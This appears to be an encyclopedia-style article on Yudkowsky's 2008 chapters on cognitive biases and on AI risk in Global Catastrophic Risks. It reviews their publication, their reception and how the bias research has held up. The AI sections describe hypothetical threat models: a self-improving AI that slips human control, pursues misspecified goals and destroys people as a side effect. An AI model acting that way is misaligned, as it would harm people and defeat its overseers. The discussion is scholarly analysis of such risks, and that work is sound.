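# Singularity Institute chapters in Global Catastrophic Risks (2008) and The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence (2014)

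## The Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the making of the 2008 volume

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Chapter 5 ("the biases chapter") surveys psychological research on errors of judgement and applies it to global risks. Chapter 15 ("the AI chapter") treats AI as something that could either destroy humanity or help it greatly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" together for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which Keith Frankish and William Ramsey edited.

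Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 as a US non-profit. They had met on a mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits. Donations funded the Institute, and Yudkowsky, its research fellow, held no university post. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

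Bostrom, by contrast, led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University that opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and the James Martin 21st Century School, and global catastrophic risk was one of its four research programmes, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risks* website. The Singularity Institute, a small charity with an online following, was published by a leading academic press through its connection to Bostrom.

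### What Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued before 2006

The oldest idea behind the AI chapter comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then find further improvements to make, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Designing a better machine takes intelligence, so a machine that is better than people at design can produce a successor that is better still. Later writers, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993, spoke of a "technological singularity", and the Institute took its name from that term.

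Bostrom had approached the subject through ethics and risk. His "Existential Risks", published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002, gave the field its central term. "Astronomical Waste", published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003, starts from the enormous number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives and spreads into space. Under ethical theories that add up everyone's well-being, losing that future would be worse than almost any other harm, so in practice doing the most good means reducing the risk of extinction. Bostrom and Ćirković repeat this conclusion in a footnote to their 2008 introduction, but warn that such theories have problems if the universe is infinite.

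The Institute published its own writings, without a journal or press. In the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit people and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He defined friendliness by outward behaviour, so copying the human instinct for friendship into a machine was at most one way to achieve it.

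Two assumptions made the task hard. An AI that can add hardware and improve its own design may pass the human level quickly, so Yudkowsky ruled out every safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a system by force. Under these assumptions, safety depended entirely on the design of the AI's goals.

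*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) discussed which goals a Friendly AI should have. In its example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. He proposed that the first Friendly AI should work out the volition of humankind as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act where those wishes agree. It would need much wider agreement to steer humanity towards one particular future than to rule one out.

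The essay was provisional and written for insiders. Yudkowsky remarked that it ought to stay current until late June, "when I plan to have an unexpected insight", and then added that the insight had taken two days. He distinguished choosing a good goal from what he considered the harder problem of specifying any goal so that a self-modifying AI would keep it and not wipe out humanity in pursuing it. He warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, an example that reappeared in the AI chapter.

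### From an Oxford visit to a printed book

The editors date the idea for the volume to 2004, before FHI existed, when Ćirković, who worked at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, spent time in Oxford with support from the Oxford Colleges Hospitality Scheme and the Open Society Foundation of Belgrade. Yudkowsky had written at least part of his contribution by the spring of 2006. On 3 May, Richard Loosemore replied to him on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, Loosemore (2006) quotes a passage that Yudkowsky had posted there from "a book chapter I recently wrote". The passage was about people's tendency to find a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

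A month later, on 4 June, Yudkowsky (2006) sent links to drafts of both chapters in *Two draft papers*, a message to eight mailing lists, most of them for transhumanists, AI enthusiasts and the Institute's own volunteers. He wrote that he might not have much time for further editing but could still submit changes if anyone found "gross mistakes". He described the biases chapter as useful to anyone new to the research on human error and advised people to read it first. He called the AI chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* point to it from then on.

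That request shows that the chapter, written for an Oxford volume, had to serve both academics unfamiliar with the Institute and the Institute's own followers. The Institute had lacked an introduction that its main researcher would defend, because Yudkowsky no longer stood by the 2001 text. Two days after the request, he wrote in his reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that he would want anyone who quoted the text to make clear that he had moved on to other approaches and higher standards, though he allowed that it was a legitimate example of what not to do.

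The Institute's copy of the biases chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2006), and the draft of the AI chapter are both dated 31 August 2006. The book was published nearly two years later, but people read the drafts online in the meantime. In August 2007 the finance blog Naked Capitalism recommended the biases chapter. Its post *On Cognitive Biases and Markets* (2007) called the chapter "a very useful primer" and drew a comparison between risks to human existence and failures of markets.

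Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks* in hardback on 3 July 2008, at 576 pages and £25, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book. FHI held a conference on the same theme two weeks later, and the press published a paperback in 2011. The book has an introduction and 21 chapters in four parts: background, risks from nature, risks from unintended consequences and risks from hostile acts. Contributors included the physicist Frank Wilczek, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner and the economist Robin Hanson. Apart from the editors, only Yudkowsky wrote more than one chapter. His 38-page chapter on AI is the second longest, after the one on nuclear terrorism, though the editors warn that page count is not a measure of how seriously they take a risk.

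### What review the chapters had

A journal editor usually sends a submitted article to two or three anonymous specialists. They can recommend rejection, and the author normally has to answer their objections before the editor accepts the article. For an invited chapter, the editors choose the author and subject before anything is written, then read the draft themselves and ask for changes. The press may show the proposal or the full manuscript to outside readers, but mainly to find out whether the book is worth publishing, and these readers seldom check every claim in every chapter.

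Bostrom and Ćirković thank one person for reading an entire draft of the 2008 volume, Cosma Shalizi, whom they describe as a "physicist and polymath". They call his critical reading close, erudite and immensely helpful. They also thank three members of staff at Oxford University Press, two people who gave scientific assistance and many others with whom they had discussed the issues. They name no referees, and there seems to be no public record of any, although FHI's page for the book quotes *Nature* on its "peer-reviewed information". The editors do not report what Shalizi criticised or what changed as a result. One reader could not have been a specialist in all the book's subjects, which range from black holes to totalitarian government.

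Yudkowsky told Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist whose work the AI chapter criticises, that the editors had asked him to quote specific people who held the views he was arguing against. He mostly felt unable to do so, because he had met those views in conversation or in quickly written emails, and it seemed unfair to hold such remarks to the standard of a publication. So he searched Hibbard's journal articles for a passage to cite. Hibbard protested, in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), that Yudkowsky had confused a general framework for AI with one particular algorithm. Yudkowsky offered to link to the protest in a footnote and wrote that he had not had room to discuss anything in detail.

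Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who wrote the volume's chapter on social collapse, replied to the drafts on a mailing list. In *Two draft papers*, Hanson (2006) called the biases chapter excellent but objected that the AI chapter gave almost no argument for a claim on which much of it depends, that a single, fairly isolated AI could go suddenly from negligible to overwhelming power. Hanson read Yudkowsky as arguing that an AI could rewrite its own code from scratch, whereas people have not redesigned the brain and natural selection has not redesigned its own workings. He answered that code is only one part of the larger system in which an AI would improve, much as genes are one part of evolution. He granted that the scenario was logically possible but saw no reason yet to think it likely.

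A journal referee might have made the same objection, and an editor could then have held the paper back until the author answered it. Hanson had no such power. The lack of formal refereeing matters much less for the biases chapter, because the experiments it reports had mostly been through review already. In the opening of the AI chapter (also available in Chinese as *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, 2006), Yudkowsky explains that cognitive bias is a settled science, so he need only cite the literature, while AI belongs to the frontier. He had found almost no technical discussion of AI as a global catastrophic risk and had to reason from his own point of view. Readers in 2008 therefore had good reason to treat the biases chapter as a review of a field and the AI chapter as one author's argument that the editors thought worth printing.

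### How the editors and Martin Rees presented AI

Bostrom and Ćirković use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An event that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars qualifies, even if some region escapes unharmed, but one that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars does not. They deliberately leave the term vague for events between these thresholds.

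The editors then sort risks by scope, intensity and probability. Scope runs from a single person through a locality and the whole globe to all future generations. Intensity runs from imperceptible through endurable to terminal, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A global catastrophic risk is at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity. An existential risk is the extreme case, one that threatens to extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically compared with what would have been possible. Because humanity cannot recover from such an event, it cannot learn from it by trial and error, so the editors want precautions.

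An obvious objection to including AI in this framework is the lack of data. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and sky surveys, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, an intellect far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. The editors concede that for many risks the analysis must rely on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement. They still consider it "misplaced scientism" to study only what rigorous methods can handle, because that would leave out many of the largest dangers. They see no clean division between scientific and speculative risks, only a range from the more to the less tractable.

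The editors add that ignorance can be a reason for caution. Someone who does not know whether a lion lives in a cave may be right to stay out even if the cave is empty, because it is subjectively unsafe for that person. The argument is sound and justifies a chapter on AI, but it does not show how large the risk is, and the editors give no probability for it.

They describe AI as neither an ongoing nor an imminent global catastrophic risk, and they accept that it is a more controversial cause for concern than pandemics. But over the long term, they regard the development of general AI beyond the level of the human brain as one of the main challenges to humanity's future, "arguably, even as *the* main challenge". They also note that a friendly superintelligence could remove many of the other risks in the book. They ask readers to separate the question of when AI will reach the human level from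 the question of how fast it will advance afterwards. Someone may expect human-level AI to take a very long time and still believe that machines would advance rapidly soon after reaching that level.

The AI chapter is in the part on unintended consequences, along with chapters on climate change, pandemics, particle accelerators and social collapse. The editors call their sorting fairly arbitrary, but this placement fits Yudkowsky's argument that the danger comes from builders who mean well and get the goals wrong.

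Martin Rees, the cosmologist who wrote the foreword, gives AI three sentences and devotes far more space to climate change, the loss of species and the misuse of biology by small groups. He observes that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention people need ever make, a thought that goes back to Good, and asks readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction. Rees admits that he once thought such matters irrelevant to practical policy, but he changed his mind because technology now gives individuals and societies the power to cause irreversible global change. He recommends the reasoning people use when they buy insurance, multiplying the probability of a disaster by its consequences, although in 2008 there was no probability for AI to use in that calculation.

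In chapter 4 of the volume, the sociologist James Hughes warns against taking talk of a singularity at face value. He traces beliefs about the end of the world across many cultures and centuries, and includes the singularity among their modern, technological forms. He argues that such beliefs can move people to useful action but easily turn into fatalism or messianic hope, and that few people who think about the far future are immune. He calls for constant self-examination. Yudkowsky pursues a similar aim in the next chapter, using laboratory evidence instead of history.

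## The 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and how its evidence has held up

Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, since even reckless governments and companies need it for their own purposes. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky concludes that if people do destroy the Earth, it will probably be by mistake. Anyone who assesses such risks therefore needs to know how human judgement fails. Most of his evidence comes from the "heuristics and biases" programme in psychology, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started around 1970. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that quickly gives a roughly correct answer, and a bias is the systematic error that comes with it.

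Yudkowsky's opening example is Substance P, an imaginary explosive that would wreck the planet if set off by a strong enough radio signal. The world's leading expert puts the threshold at about 4,000 terawatts, is 99% confident that it lies above 500 terawatts and 99% confident that it lies below 80,000, and calls 10 terawatts impossible. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early landmark in the assessment of nuclear accidents, questioned its experts in the same way. Yudkowsky thinks the procedure looks reasonable but invites at least two serious errors. One is that people who are asked for a best guess first then set the limits too close to it.

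### Availability, hindsight and black swans

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. People greatly overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Combs and Slovic (1979) counted the deaths that two newspapers reported. The errors in people's estimates correlated at .85 and .89 with the papers' selective coverage, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation does not prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting.

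Yudkowsky adds evidence from flood plains, where people refuse even heavily subsidised insurance and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. He infers that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers one. That is plausible, but the mortality experiment also supports the opposite prediction. People overestimated the frequency of rare, dramatic deaths they had read about, and someone who has read a great deal about the end of the world might overestimate its likelihood too. Availability is therefore a reason to distrust untutored estimates of extinction risk, but it doesn't settle whether they are too low or too high.

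Hindsight bias makes past events look more predictable than they were. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) based an experiment on a real lawsuit about a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge that the city had hired nobody to watch. They told subjects that the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Among subjects who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to require precautions. Among those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Explicitly telling subjects to avoid hindsight bias made no real difference, as 56% of them still found the city negligent.

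For global risks, this means people learn too little from past disasters. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the warnings about its rubber seals looked obvious. But to prevent the accident, engineers would have had to act on every warning that seemed equally serious at the time, which would have cost far more than fixing the seals.

The writer Nassim Taleb blames hindsight and availability for poor preparation against "black swans", rare events with enormous effects. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. Its average result is 0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000, a loss of $10.20, but it looks like a steady winner for long periods. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money and in 1998 began to lose about $100 million a day. This part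 of the chapter relies on cases and arithmetic rather than experiments, but it does show that a short run of good results is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster that would end it.

### A detailed disaster and the broader event

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test, 88 undergraduates read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned for social justice, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". This ranking cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

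Tversky and Kahneman, in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), tested the same idea with disasters. In April 1982 they asked half of a group of 245 students in British Columbia to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in the coming year that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

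Some invented figures show why this is impossible. Suppose the chance of a severe earthquake in California during the year is 10%, and the chance that it would cause the flood is 5%. The chance of both the earthquake and the resulting flood is then 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%. But a hurricane or a failed dam could also cause a flood. If there is a 1% chance of that in a year without the earthquake, it adds 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 0.9%. The total chance of a flood is therefore 1.4%, nearly three times the chance of a flood caused by the earthquake.

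Adding detail widens the gap. If half of all earthquake floods would come from a burst dam, and half of those would happen at night, the chance of a night-time dam burst after an earthquake is 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125%. The added details make the scene easier to picture but only a quarter as likely, while the chance of a deadly flood from any cause is still 1.4%.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people make this mistake because it is easier to judge how likely a flood would be after an earthquake (5% in this example) than how likely the two are together (0.5%), and the larger number raises their estimate. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, made the same error. The average estimate was 0.14% for the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations in 1983, and 0.47% for a Russian invasion of Poland followed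 by a suspension.

Each forecaster saw only one version. Yudkowsky points out in his blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* that the forecasters therefore could not have compared the two and taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". But this also means that no forecaster contradicted himself. Someone who reads about an invasion may learn of a route to a crisis that he had not thought of, and may reasonably raise his estimate. If so, the forecasters who saw the shorter version failed to imagine enough causes, and the right correction would be to raise the estimate for the broad event as well as lower the one for the story.

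The fallacy also depends on how researchers ask the question. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% chose the second. When the age referred to a different man, which removed the causal link, the error rate fell to 29%. Asking about numbers of people instead of probabilities also greatly reduces the error. The finding has held up, but people can often avoid the mistake when the problem makes the overlap between the groups clear. That remedy is harder to use for extinction, because it can happen only once and there is no group of cases to count.

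Yudkowsky applies the lesson to reassuring stories too. Suppose humanity is safe from some weapon only if five safeguards all work, and each has a 90% chance of working. If they fail independently, the chance that all five work is about 59%. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in such a chain succeeds, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things happens. With seven independent dangers of 10% each, the chance of at least one is about 52%. Extinction is an event of this second kind, since any of the risks in the book could cause it. So Yudkowsky prefers defences against many threats to defences against one vivid scenario.

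### Confirmation bias, anchoring and the affect heuristic

Peter Wason (1960) told his subjects that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and let them test other sets of three until they felt sure they knew the rule. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and announce that rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Only 21% of subjects found it, and Yudkowsky reports that the success rate in replications is usually about 20%. The subjects had mostly tested sets that would confirm their guess rather than refute it.

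The bias grows when people care about the answer. Taber and Lodge (2000) gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and reading a balanced set made their views more extreme. Those who knew most about politics showed the bias more strongly, because they had more material for counter-arguments. Readers of a paper that calls a catastrophe impossible have to trust that its authors checked the welcome equations as carefully as the unwelcome ones. Yudkowsky also warns that if a mere suggestion of existential risk could shut down a project, scientists would stop making such suggestions. He admits he does not know how to solve this.

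Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just encountered. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 (Yudkowsky's chapter mistakenly says it stopped at 15) and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In other experiments, people denied that a number had influenced them when it had.

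Later work has confirmed the core of the anchoring finding. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples from several countries. Four of their questions tested anchoring. After seeing a number that was clearly too high or too low, participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Anchoring appeared on every question in every sample. The gap between those shown high and low numbers ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's original work, though the designs differed too much for an exact comparison.

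Such consistency is unusual in psychology. In *Many labs 2* (2018), a larger replication project with 15,305 participants, only 15 of 28 findings showed a significant effect in the original direction. But Klein and colleagues did not use a random wheel for their anchoring questions, so participants could reasonably have thought that a number from the experimenter was informative. Their replication strongly supports the claim that seeing a number shifts people's estimates toward it, but gives less support to Yudkowsky's stronger claim that this happens even when the number is visibly irrelevant.

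Yudkowsky extends the idea to fiction. Journalists who write about AI often mention the *Terminator* films, and he suspects that the films influence them as if they were a historical case that could happen again. He calls this "generalization from fictional evidence". The anchoring experiments don't test it directly. The nearest results in the replication project are discouraging, because two studies of brief exposure to images failed to replicate. Seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and seeing money did not make them more favourable to the existing social system. A whole film might well influence people where a background picture does not, but that would need its own evidence.

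People who rely on the affect heuristic let a general feeling that something is good or bad stand in for separate judgements about it. Slovic and colleagues (2002) asked people how strongly they supported buying safety equipment for an airport, on a scale from 0 to 20. A measure "saving 150 lives" scored 10.4 on average, and one "saving 98% of 150 lives" scored 13.6, though it would save fewer people. Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high lowered their estimate of the risks, although the information did not cover risks.

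A powerful technology can have both large benefits and large risks, so this habit would mislead people about AI in particular. Klein and colleagues did not repeat these two experiments, but they did repeat a related one in which people choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, described either by the lives saved or by the deaths. The wording still changed people's choices, by about half as much as in the original study.

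### Scope neglect and the dispute over valuation surveys

Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Yudkowsky calls this scope neglect and fears that it also applies to human deaths, so that a danger that grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million does not seem ten times as bad.

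The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and this image determines how much they would pay, regardless of the number of birds. Other explanations are that people pay for a feeling of moral satisfaction, or that they have a fixed sum in mind for "the environment" and give it in answer to any question about nature.

Economists have argued for decades over what such surveys measure. The dispute intensified after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when the method could affect how much a company owed for damage to wildlife. Critics argued that insensitivity to scope proved the answers were not real valuations. Defenders, including the economist Richard Carson, replied that better surveys usually do find higher payments for larger benefits.

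Yudkowsky's own examples fit a middle position, in which people respond to scope, but weakly. When Carson and Mitchell (1995) described risks from chlorinated drinking water that differed by a factor of 600, the amount people said they would pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four. Residents of four western American states said they would pay 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

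Money is also a poor measure of concern. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000 at the same rate, and may not have it. Limited household budgets can therefore explain part of the flat response even if people grasp large numbers, but not why a hundred times as many birds added only $8. There is good reason to think that concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims, though the claim that people ignore scope altogether is too strong.

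### Overconfidence in students, engineers and doctors

Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions, such as total egg production in the United States. If the ranges had been well judged, about 20 in 1,000 answers would have fallen outside them, but 426 did. Other groups gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values as the ends of their ranges and still missed 38% of the time. Training reduced one group's misses from 34% to 19%, compared with a target of 2%.

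Experts were overconfident too. Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. In a study of 1,531 patients with a cough, when doctors were most confident that a patient had pneumonia, they put the probability at 88% on average, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

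People tend to underestimate how long their plans will take. Buehler and colleagues (1994) asked psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students took 55 days, 22 days longer than they had expected and 7 days longer than their own worst-case estimate.

Overconfidence has the widest support of the chapter's laboratory findings in the literature that Yudkowsky cites. A 1982 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues covered 34 experiments and overwhelmingly found overconfidence. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert calls a disaster "a million to one" by judgement alone, the true odds may be closer to 20 to 1, though he warns that this is not an exact conversion. The figure should not become a rule, because it comes from tests with many questions, and the mixture of true and false claims in such tests may differ greatly from the mixture among proposed ways for the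 world to end.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for probabilities calculated from hard data or from a precise, well-confirmed theory. Lottery companies, for example, can rely on odds of one in 100 million because the mathematics is sound. How far a small probability can be trusted therefore depends largely on whether it comes from such a calculation or from someone's sense of what is likely.

### Bystanders in the laboratory and on camera

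The last effect, bystander apathy, comes from social psychology. Latané and Darley (1969) let smoke seep under the door of a room where people were waiting. When the subject was alone, 75% reported it. When three subjects waited together, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When the subject waited with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% went for help. In another experiment, 85% of people who thought they were the only witness to an apparent epileptic seizure tried to help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it.

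The bystander effect has two standard explanations. One is that each person feels less responsible when others are present. The other is that each person looks for signs of danger in the others' calm faces, while the others do the same. People often ask Yudkowsky why so few people act on existential risks if the risks are real, and he uses the bystander effect to answer. He suggests that some people may be waiting to see whether anyone else reacts.

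He also claims that as a group grows, the chance that anyone acts falls, as well as the chance that each person does. The smoke experiment supports this, but the seizure experiment does not. Its participants sat in separate rooms and the other "witnesses" were recordings, so the 31% is the rate at which a single real person helped. If five real people each had an independent 31% chance of helping, at least one would help about 84% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate for a single witness.

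Studies of real streets provide further evidence against collective apathy. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?* (2019), studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four stepped in, and each additional bystander raised the odds of help by a factor of 1.10. The article *Bystander Effect* describes similar evidence from a 2008 reanalysis by Stalder, who found a miscalculation in an influential 1981 review. The corrected figures showed that victims were more likely to get help from larger groups, at least when the bystanders could not all see one another.

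The camera study has limits. Philpot and colleagues counted a calming gesture as an intervention. According to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*, many of the places they filmed had a high density of bars and nightclubs, where drink may have made people bolder. The study didn't compare crowds with people who were alone, so it leaves open whether each person is more reluctant to intervene in a crowd, an effect that Philpot and colleagues call well replicated.

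A street fight also differs from Yudkowsky's subject because everyone can see that it is a fight. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology explains that obvious danger can weaken or even reverse the bystander effect, because it removes doubt about whether anyone needs help. A risk from a technology that does not yet exist is more ambiguous, like smoke that might be steam. The popular picture of the apathetic crowd has lost much of its support, but it is still reasonable to think that people take others' calm as evidence of safety when a risk is ambiguous. A global risk may also need the work of thousands, whereas one volunteer can be enough to help a stranger in a fight.

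### The "final caution" and Yudkowsky's own concerns

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns that every true but uncomfortable idea will seem to fit at least one psychological error. Someone who knows ten biases can find one in any argument, and so never has to change their mind. Taber and Lodge's best-informed students had this problem. Yudkowsky therefore asks readers to show that an opponent has the facts wrong before turning to the opponent's psychology, which he considers irrelevant if the facts are right.

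Yudkowsky takes his example from AI. He reads the journalist Joel Garreau as treating slow growth in machine intelligence as a more mature idea than sudden growth, and replies that the speed is a technical question that judgements about maturity cannot answer. He is right, and the same point protects his opponents, because diagnosing the people who doubt a sudden rise in intelligence does not show that one will happen.

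He applies the research to himself in two places. He had once claimed a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and he now calls this "complete gibberish". He also recalls that he once worried about engineered viruses but not at all about AI, from which he expected the greatest benefits. After more detailed work, he came to think that the most beneficial technologies carried the hardest risks. He presents this change as a recovery from the affect heuristic.

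Both confessions concern views he had already given up, and he is less strict with the ones he still held. When he asks why more people do not act on existential risk, he lists overconfidence, poor memory for past extinctions, neglect of the stakes, the influence of films and several other errors, but not the possibility that some people have examined a particular risk and found the argument weak. He also mentions his AI chapter as a source of strategies that would protect humanity against many dangers at once, without asking how many uncertain steps such a strategy would need. By his own standard, he should multiply the probabilities of the steps, as with the flood, both for a story in which an AI becomes powerful, acquires harmful goals and defeats every attempt to stop it, and for one in which friendly AI saves everyone.

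### From laboratory questions to unprecedented risks

Experts almost certainly share these biases. Kahneman recalled in his Nobel lecture that his first joint article with Tversky examined the casual judgements of researchers with good statistical training and found systematic errors. The forecasters in Istanbul, the engineers and the doctors fit the same pattern. Higher stakes do not seem to help either, because people make these mistakes when they do not know how to do better. Kachelmeier and Shehata (1992) offered people in China the equivalent of three months' salary, and Yudkowsky cites their work among the evidence that incentives leave biases in place.

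The evidence is harder to apply to a risk that has never occurred. Researchers can measure overconfidence about egg production because they know how many eggs were produced. They cannot check estimates of human extinction that way, and experts on the subject cannot learn from their errors. This is a reason to expect worse judgement than in the laboratory, but it does not show whether experts overestimate or underestimate the risk. Yudkowsky thinks people treat the end of the world as a kind of myth and discuss it with a calm they would never show about the death of a child. He wanted experimental research on the psychology of existential risks, but none existed yet, so he calls this observation anecdotal.

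Yudkowsky recommends that every committee about a possible disaster include someone who knows both the science in question and the research on bias. Such a person might look for errors like those physicists have made before. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin wrongly concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old. Yudkowsky wants both kinds of knowledge in one person because only a physicist could have found the missing reaction. His evidence that knowing about bias would help is mixed. Training roughly halved the errors in people's confidence ranges, but a warning about hindsight bias had no effect on mock jurors.

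## The 2008 chapter on AI: why a capable machine need not share human goals

Yudkowsky (2006) opens the AI chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. AI researchers are known for promising a great deal and delivering little, which he attributes to how easily people believe they know what an AI will do. He doubts that the difficulty of the work explains it, since making a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, but astronomers are not known for promising to make one. This error does little harm when programs only disappoint their makers, but it could do far more if the makers of a very powerful AI wrongly believed that it would be friendly.

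The text that Bostrom and Cirkovic printed does not number its premises, but the argument has six steps:

1. People predict other minds by imagining themselves in their place, which works because human minds share one basic design.
2. Possible AI designs differ from people, and from one another, far more than people differ among themselves, so this method is unreliable for AI.
3. It is safer to think of an AI as an optimization process, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities.
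4. The power of such a process does not determine its target.
5. Outcomes that people would welcome are a small part of what is possible, and a process will not aim at them unless something in its design makes it do so.
6. A powerful enough process with a different target could destroy people as a side effect.

Yudkowsky concludes that builders must choose an AI's goals deliberately and understand its design well enough to know that the AI has those goals.

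### How people picture other minds

Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why people can predict one another. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene, independently of the others. Then only (1/2)^10 of the population, or one in 1,024, has the complete organ. A gene that is useful only alongside nine others brings almost no advantage while the others are uncommon. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of the species has its parts. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Likewise, according to research he cites, people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

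Early humans never met a powerful intelligence that was not human, so imagining themselves in another's place served them well. The habit misleads when applied to anything else, and people seldom notice. Barrett and Keil (1996) studied people who firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. When they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing after another. Other subjects heard the same stories about Uncomp, an imaginary computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They also gave the computer human limits, though significantly less often. The experiment shows that people slip into human assumptions when they retell a story, but not that engineers do so when they analyse a design.

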